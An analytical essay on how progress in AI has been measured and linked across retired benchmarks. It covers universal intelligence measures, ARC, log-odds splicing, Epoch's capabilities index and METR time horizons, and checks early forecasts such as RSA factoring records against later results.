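Here *V* is the total reward that system *π* can expect in environment *μ*, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer can simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many.

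No program can calculate *K* in general, so the formula can't be used directly as a test. Legg and Veness approximated it by generating thousands of random programs in a language with only eight basic symbols and using each as a small environment. They tested six kinds of learning program, and in the longest runs the scores followed the expected order, from zero for random actions to the highest for the most sophisticated method. This single comparison did not track progress over time. Most of the well-known systems of the period would have needed major changes before they could be tested this way. An image classifier, for example, cannot act in an environment and collect rewards.

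The scores also depend on the programming language, because an environment with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a suitable choice of language can push the theoretically ideal system, AIXI, arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Legg and Veness had already accepted that bad choices exist, but argued that a simple, natural language should give sensible results. Small changes to their own language made little difference, which is some reassurance in practice, though they admitted it was only one data point.

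Critics also disliked the weights. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. Brundage objected that the measure rewards success in environments with no economic or human relevance and would therefore be a poor guide to AI's effects on jobs.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued against measuring skill, however many tasks a test included, because developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program's skill may reflect only its programmers' intelligence, whereas a person who plays chess well must have learned to do so. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the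 new tasks differed from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, one after ten examples and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions in the AI Index. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge close to what people are born with, so that neither people nor machines gain much from special preparation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet lists the assumed knowledge explicitly, which partly answers the objection by making comparisons fairer, but this doesn't establish that success on the puzzles carries over to other tasks.

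Chollet's paper appeared in November 2019, too late for anyone to build a record with it before 2020. Researchers have since based a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI on its definition of intelligence. Although the definition has stayed the same, the puzzles have changed, so following scores over the years still requires connecting one version of the test to the next.

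## How can a record continue after its task is retired?

When a test ended or changed, the people keeping the early records responded in one of six ways.

| What they did | Example | What has to be true | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the line | AI Index, parsing, 2019 | Nothing | All later progress |
| Drew the successor's line beside the old one | EFF, questions about photographs | Nothing, if readers don't compare the two heights | The size of the gain between the tests |
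| Moved to another split of the same data | AI Index, ImageNet after the contest | Both splits are equally hard, and nobody tunes to the new one | The protection of a hidden test set |
| Kept old systems running and tested them again | Chess and Go rating lists | Old programs still run as they used to | Systems that nobody can run any more |
| Drew new problems from the same distribution | SAT competition, random problems | New problems are as hard as the old ones | Comparisons on individual problems |
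| Changed the quantity measured | AI Index, ImageNet training time | The new quantity matters to readers | Any link to the old scores |

Stopping the line and drawing two lines are the safest choices because they require no claim about how hard the tests are. But they don't answer the forecaster's question, and readers can easily mistake the end of a line for the end of progress in the field. Switching to training time doesn't answer the question either, because it measures how quickly teams can reach an accuracy that machines had already achieved.

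Drawing new problems works well when a program generates them. The random SAT problems came from fixed settings, so the sets differed from year to year only by chance. Drawing new problems is much harder when people have to choose photographs, as the drop of 11 to 14 points on the second ImageNet test showed. Recht and colleagues point out that a benchmark's makers could take a simpler approach and collect twice as many examples as they need, split them at random and hide one half for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

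The best evidence for linking an old test to a new one comes from running old systems on the new test or new systems on the old one. The chess rating lists kept matching old programs against new ones, while PASCAL VOC ran new programs on old photographs. This retesting has to happen while both tests still separate systems, because new systems eventually all score near 100% on the old test, and old systems may score near zero on the new one.

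Some comparisons kept fewer conditions the same. Grace reproduced a chart of translation scores for research groups that had entered the US standards agency NIST's evaluations in both 2008 and 2009. Most scored higher in 2009. Because the chart follows the same groups, stronger newcomers can't have raised the average, but the 2009 texts may have been easier. Her face-recognition series used the same metric across three evaluations, with the rate of false matches held at 0.001, but each evaluation used a different set of pictures.

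### A worked splice

Suppose that system S2 took both an old test, A, and a new one, B.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 60% | – |
| S2 | 80% | 30% |
| S3 | – | 45% |

What would S3 have scored on A? The simplest answer adds its 15-point lead over S2:

80 + (45 − 30) = 95%

This assumes that a point is worth the same on both tests. It can't be right in general, because an S3 that scored 51% on B would get 101% on A.

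Multiplying by the ratio of the scores is worse:

80 × 45/30 = 120%

This assumes that scores rise by the same proportion on both tests, which is impossible when S2 already scores 80% on A. One could apply the ratio to errors instead. S3 makes 55 errors on B for every 70 that S2 makes, so its error rate on A would be 20% × 55/70 = 15.7%, for a score of about 84%. That score is possible, but it is 11 points below the first answer.

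The third method uses odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. S2's odds on A are 80/20 = 4. On B, S2's odds are 30/70 = 0.429 and S3's are 45/55 = 0.818, which is 1.91 times as high. Carrying that factor over to A gives

4 × 1.91 = 7.64, and 7.64/8.64 = 88%

On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition: 1.39 + 0.65 = 2.03. Converted back to a percentage, the result can never pass 100%. The method assumes, as a chain of Elo ratings does, that S3's lead over S2 is the same size whichever test (or opponent) they face. If each test has 1,000 questions, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 86 to 91%.

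The lead may not be the same size, though. If A's questions are all about equally hard, a small improvement in a system changes its score a lot, and if they range from trivial to very hard, it changes the score less. A more general rule is

log-odds on A = *u* × log-odds on B + *v*

and the simple shift assumes that *u* is 1. If *u* is 0.5, S3 scores 85%, and if it is 2, S3 scores 94%. One shared system can't reveal *u*. That takes at least two, with clearly different scores, and preferably many more.

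### Trying the methods on real scores

Recht and colleagues tested dozens of systems on both the old and new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so their results can be used to check the three methods. Suppose the best system had been tested only on the new version, and one older network were the only system tested on both. On CIFAR-10, the older network scored 93.5% on the old test and 85.2% on the new one, where the best system scored 95.5%. On ImageNet, the older network is AlexNet, which scored 56.5% on the old test and 44.0% on the new one. The system with the best score on the old ImageNet test scored 72.2% on the new one.

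| Estimate of the best system's old score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Adding points | 103.8% | 84.7% |
| Multiplying by the ratio | 104.8% | 92.7% |
| Shifting the log-odds | 98.1% | 81.1% |
| Actual score | 98.4% | 82.9% |

Shifting the log-odds comes close on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Adding points does equally well on ImageNet, where the scores are far from the ceiling, but fails on CIFAR-10, where they are near it. Two cases don't prove much, and these are easy ones because Recht and colleagues built the new tests to resemble the old.

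Linking PASCAL VOC to COCO was harder. The COCO-trained detector beat the PASCAL-trained one on COCO, so all three methods predicted that it would also win on PASCAL, but it scored 26.8% there against the other's 29.6%. When two systems rank in a different order on each test, no conversion formula can join the records accurately.

### When the shared system was tuned to the old test

The PASCAL-trained detector had an advantage on its home test, and S2 might have one too. Suppose S2's developers tuned it to test A, and it would have scored only 75% on fresh questions of the same kind. Its odds would then be 3 instead of 4, and S3's estimated score would fall from 88% to 85% (or from 95% to 90% if the splice is made by adding points). The original splice included the effect of S2's tuning in S3's estimate, and the error would carry over to any later system linked through S3.

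More shared systems don't necessarily help, because everyone competing on A had a reason to tune to it. If S1 had the same advantage as S2, the gap between S1 and S3 still holds. A more serious problem is that S2's developers probably hadn't prepared it for test B, while S3's developers had access to B for months. Part of the 15-point lead on B may also come from tuning, which again makes progress look too fast.

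### Why so few systems took both tests

Most AI systems before 2020 did one task. An ImageNet network chose among 1,000 fixed labels, so researchers had to retrain it to sort photographs into Caltech's 256 categories, and the retrained network was no longer quite the same system. Eckersley and Nasser's metric for generality required one system to handle every solved problem, and they marked it unsolved. Shoham and colleagues describe GLUE, introduced only in 2018, as an effort to encourage language "systems not tailored to specific tasks".

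Old code was often missing too. Recht and colleagues wanted to include Fisher vectors, the best approach to ImageNet before neural networks. They found no public code that reached the published accuracy, so they wrote their own. Its top-5 accuracy was 17% below the figure from the 2012 contest, and they warned readers not to treat it as an exact reproduction. If someone had used it as the overlap between two tests, the older methods would have looked much weaker than they were.

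Hardly anyone had a professional reason to rerun old entries. Researchers got credit for new results, and the volunteers who kept tables were already struggling to copy the published ones. Eckersley and Nasser's plan for the Loebner Prize and Grace's plan for old algorithms were only suggestions. Those who did rerun entries were contest organisers who already had the programs or answers on a server, and chess enthusiasts, who did it for fun.

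### Linked indices since 2025

Language models removed the first of these obstacles. One model can take dozens of tests without retraining, so overlap now appears as a by-product of ordinary testing. The research group Epoch AI uses it to place models and benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and four colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind:

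score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, and *D* and *α* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. This is the log-odds splice with a separate slope for each benchmark. It is also item response theory with each benchmark treated as a single question. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because so few scores give little information about how the benchmarks relate. A shifted or stretched scale would fit the data equally well, so they anchored it by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The formula therefore predicts WinoGrande scores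 of 83% and 93%, a difference of only ten points after more than two years of progress.

With this many links, Ho and colleagues could also check for the tuning problem. They split benchmarks from 2024 onwards by whether leading companies had published scores on them, then fitted the scale to each group separately. Models rated 0.12 units higher on the group with published scores, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year. The difference could be due to chance. The check is rough because it assumes that companies tune to the tests whose scores they publish, but none of the early records had enough overlap for such a check.

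Combining all results into one number hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about identifying where photographs were taken. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) presents a similar scale for 757 models, and its scores for 504 of them have a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's. Its data were not enough to determine whether capability is one thing or several. If the two scales draw on many of the same published scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

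Changing scales are still a problem. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking organisation, rescales its combined index whenever it revises the tests, much as the Swedish chess list changed its level. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) therefore used the individual scores to fit a new scale, with GPT-4o set at zero. The resulting record starts in April 2024.

Epoch's index doesn't cover models from before 2020 either. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and excludes every model released before 2023 because the data are too sparse. Several of the tests are older, including SuperGLUE and the ARC science questions from the AI Index, and LAMBADA, a word-prediction test from EFF's notebook. So the index includes some of the early records' tests but not the systems that first took them. *The Price of Intelligence* likewise measures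 older models worst, because they have fewer scores.

One series goes back to 2019 because its makers tested old models again. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Nearly all the existing tasks took people at least a minute and were far too hard for GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, so the team wrote 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The estimate was about 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest available models and used the originals' release dates.

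This record also needed a splice within a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published by METR, the non-profit evaluator where most of Kwa's team worked, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though many of the tasks were the same.

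METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, and carried their old estimates into the new series unchanged. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. GPT-4's estimate fell on the new tasks, which suggests that the older models' estimates might have fallen too. But the series covers about twelve doublings, so even halving those three estimates would change the long trend only slightly. This method works well enough for language models, but it can't be extended to AlexNet or the chess programs because they can't attempt the tasks.

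## Which trends and judgements held up?

The people who kept the early records also drew conclusions from them, and later results now test several of those conclusions.

| Claim | Made | Later figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest number factored grows by 5.5 digits a year | 2013 | 2.3 digits a year from 2009 to September 2026 | Much too fast |
| Algorithms mostly improve in small steps | 2013 | No ten-year jump in Swedish chess ratings up to 2018 or in ImageNet errors in 2012 | Mostly right |
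| Chess programs gain about 50 Elo points a year | 2013 | About 40 a year from 2011 to 2025 on CCRL's blitz list | Roughly right |
| Errors in transcribing conversation level off at 20–50% | 2012 | 5.8% on Switchboard in 2016 | Wrong |
| One model will score 90 on SuperGLUE by May 2020 (90% likely) | 2019 | 88.9 in late 2019, 90.3 by January 2021 | Wrong |

### Factoring slowed down

Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year was a fair description of the past. By June 1993 the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had factored had 120 digits, according to MathWorld (2003). When she wrote in 2013, the record was RSA-768, with 232 digits, so the average over those two decades was about 5.6 digits a year. (Her own text gives the record as 222 digits, which is ten too few.)

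The next record took ten years. The last column below shows how large the record would have been if it had grown by 5.5 digits a year from 2009.

| Number | Factored | Bits | Digits | Digits on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 2009 | 768 | 232 | 232 |
| RSA-240 | December 2019 | 795 | 240 | 287 |
| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 829 | 250 | 288 |
| RSA-260 | 3 September 2026 | 862 | 260 | 324 |
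| RSA-896 | 19 September 2026 | 896 | 270 | 324 |

The record grew by 1.8 digits a year up to February 2020 and by 3 digits a year after that. The average since 2009 is 2.3, less than half of Grace's rate. Counting from 2013 gives 3 digits a year, because she wrote four years into a pause. On the old trend, someone would have factored a 1,024-bit number, which has 309 digits, around the end of 2023. The 1,024-bit challenge number was still unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*

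The most likely reason for the slowdown is that people stopped using more and more computing time to set records. Grace had found that the processor time behind each record grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990, but that growth did not continue. RSA-768 took about 2,000 core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year), according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, needed only about 1,000 core-years for RSA-240, although their cores were newer. RSA-250 took about 2,700, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). The prizes, including $75,000 for RSA-896, were also no longer on offer.

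Methods went on improving during the pause. Boudot and colleagues also set a record for discrete logarithms, a related problem that the same method can solve. The method's running time for a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 795-bit problem should take about 2.2 times as much work as a 768-bit one. But on similar hardware, the most computationally demanding step took Boudot and colleagues 25% less time than the same step took in the 768-bit record of 2016. That step had become about three times as efficient in about three years. This figure is rough, because they warn that the formula is imprecise, and it covers only discrete logarithms. Still, it is close to the comparison Grace lacked for factoring, where the hardware stays the same and only the method changes.

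The two records of September 2026 came from moving existing software to graphics processors (GPUs). Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250, told Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing, or roughly 8,000 core-years. Eric Lu of the company Cognition did it in about 13.5 GPU-years, by the monitoring site's figures, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of the older cores. Hall doubted at first that AI had played a part, but kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits AI agents as well as GPUs. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring the larger number with Anthropic's model Claude. His run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

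### Small steps and turning points

Grace's finding that algorithms mostly improve in small steps has held up better. AI Impacts later looked for sudden jumps throughout the history of technology, and Grace (2020) summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015; last substantially updated in 2020), 20 of 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a century. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of its trend.

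AI Impacts found a clear jump, equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, in 32% of the trends it studied. That share is too high to apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. An informal count in *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8%.

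Neither of the two AI trends in the survey jumped ahead by even ten years of progress. For chess, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Swedish ratings cover only 34 years. Clear jumps of more than a century of progress occurred about once per thousand years of a trend, so at that rate the ratings had only about a 3% chance of containing one. That average includes very old trends with poor data, and the true chance for a young, fast-moving field could be quite different.

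The other trend was the ImageNet error rate, which AI Impacts used to assess AlexNet's win in 2012. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between the first two contests, then by 9.4 points the next year with AlexNet. That put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend, or about four years on a logarithmic scale and six using the inverse of the error rate. All three figures are based on only two earlier data points, and the contest changed many of its categories between those two years.

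AlexNet is better described as a change in the rate of progress than as a jump. The winning error fell by about 9% from 2010 to 2011, but by an average of a third a year from 2012 to 2017. A chart ending in 2012 could not have shown that the faster rate would last, but some researchers expected it to. In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the kind of network AlexNet used, called the win a "defining moment" for computer vision. His judgement was a better guide to the next five years than any trend line in her study.

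The same measure applies to the factoring records of 2026. At the earlier rate of 1.8 digits a year, RSA-260 came about a year late. RSA-896 followed 16 days later with ten more digits, equal to between five and six years of progress at that rate. Even together, the two records fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Go may be the exception among the early records, since AlphaGo broke the trend, but the size of the break is unclear because of the gap in the server's data.

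### A plateau that ended and a forecast that came too early

Grace's study also included expert opinions on machine learning, and several were too pessimistic. Ernest Davis wrote in 2012 that the best software for vision and language usually levelled off "considerably below human abilities", with important exceptions. Roger Moore thought that error rates for conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20 to 50%. Four years later, Microsoft's system had error rates far below that on both Switchboard and CallHome. Moore's curve described the methods of its day reasonably well but could not account for a change of method.

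The AI Index made the opposite mistake with SuperGLUE, the set of harder language tasks. Perrault and colleagues called progress on it "remarkably rapid" in 2019 and published a forecast based on 127 predictions. The median prediction was a 90% chance that a single model would score at least 90 by May 2020.

The first score above 90 in the AI Index's account is DeBERTa's from January 2021, about eight months after the deadline. Even that score would not strictly have counted, because Microsoft combined the answers of several models to get it. The prediction must have seemed safe, since Google's T5 was already only 1.1 points short. But closing that gap meant correcting a tenth of T5's remaining errors, and some of those questions may have had doubtful answers.

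A 90% forecast should fail one time in ten, so one miss does not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated. It does illustrate the risk of extrapolating a steep trend close to a test's ceiling. The forecast also mattered little by the time it failed, because an eight-month delay on one test is weak evidence of how fast language models were improving in general.

### EFF's open problems in 2026

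Eckersley and Nasser expected some problems in their notebook to start with no metrics, and wrote that they would "need to start proposing some". In 2017, the problems without a usable measure included finding proofs, writing software from specifications and finding security bugs. AI systems have since made large advances on the first two and on work close to the third.

**Finding proofs.** In November 2026, as Eisele describes, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. The question, an algebraic counterpart of whether P equals NP, had been open since the late 1970s. EFF's tags ran from what most people can do to what nobody can do, and a result like this belongs at or near the top.

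**Writing software.** Weis used Claude to adapt a complicated factoring program to a different kind of processor, and the result set a world record. He started from working code, which made the task easier in one respect than writing a program from a specification. Software is the only area here with results covering a long period, because Kwa and colleagues tested old models.

**Finding security bugs.** The nearest example is from cryptography. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA with fewer resources, one for forging signatures and one for factoring keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A weakness in how people use a cipher differs from a bug in a program, but finding either requires spotting a flaw that the designers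 missed.

EFF's test of generality is whether a single system can solve every problem counted as solved. In August 2017, those problems already ranged from chess and Atari games to transcribing telephone calls. General models can now attempt many of them, but nobody seems to have tested one system on the whole list.

Without scores from 2017, these examples show how far AI has come but not how fast. Progress on proofs may have been steady for years or may have come mostly in 2026, and EFF's notebook doesn't show which. Even a test on which every program scored zero would have helped, because it would have shown when a program first succeeded.

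### Did the records show general language models coming?

The notebook did contain the right kind of data. It tracked how well programs predicted text, which is the task that general language models learn from in the first stage of their training. One common measure is perplexity. If a program gives the word that actually comes next a probability *pᵢ*, then over *n* words

perplexity = 2^(−(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *pᵢ*)

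A program that always gives the right word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The Hutter Prize series also measured how well programs predict text, but in bits per character. An English word takes up about six characters, including the space after it, so the best score of 1.27 bits in 2017 corresponds to a perplexity of 2^(6 × 1.27), or about 197. The lower end of Claude Shannon's estimate for people, 0.6 bits, corresponds to a perplexity of about 12. The conversion is rough, partly because the prize uses Wikipedia text that includes formatting codes, but the gap between programs and people was clearly large.

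Eckersley and Nasser marked this metric as solved in September 2017. Anyone who relied on that label would have stopped watching just as further gains in prediction were about to matter most. LAMBADA, another test in the notebook, gave a better hint of why they would matter. The program must predict the last word of a passage, chosen so that people could guess the word from the whole text but not from the final sentence alone. To do well, it has to keep track of who did what several sentences earlier, so better prediction requires something closer to understanding a story.

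On a favourable reading, the early records tracked the right areas. They showed the shift to neural networks in vision, speech and Go, and they covered text prediction before most people outside the field had heard of it. By 2019 the AI Index was also reporting results on GLUE and SuperGLUE, where a high score required handling many language tasks.

The less favourable reading is that the record-keepers counted what was easy to count. Atari games supplied nearly half of EFF's metrics, and the main measures in the AI Index's first three reports did not include text prediction. The notebook's format was part of the problem. Eckersley and Nasser wanted each metric to state that "software is able to learn to do X" from training data of type Y. This format suits a program that learns to label photographs from labelled photographs, but it does not easily fit a model that learns from a large body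 of general text and can then translate, answer questions and write code.

The second reading explains more. The notebook contained the prediction scores, but nothing in it connected them to other abilities, so a reader in 2017 had little reason to watch them more closely than the scores for Pitfall!. Seeing the connection would have required giving the same language model many different tests and checking whether its scores rose together as its predictions improved. Grace had warned that easily measured tasks would tend to overstate the progress people care about. For general language models, such tasks understated it instead, because much of what the models learned to do had no metric.
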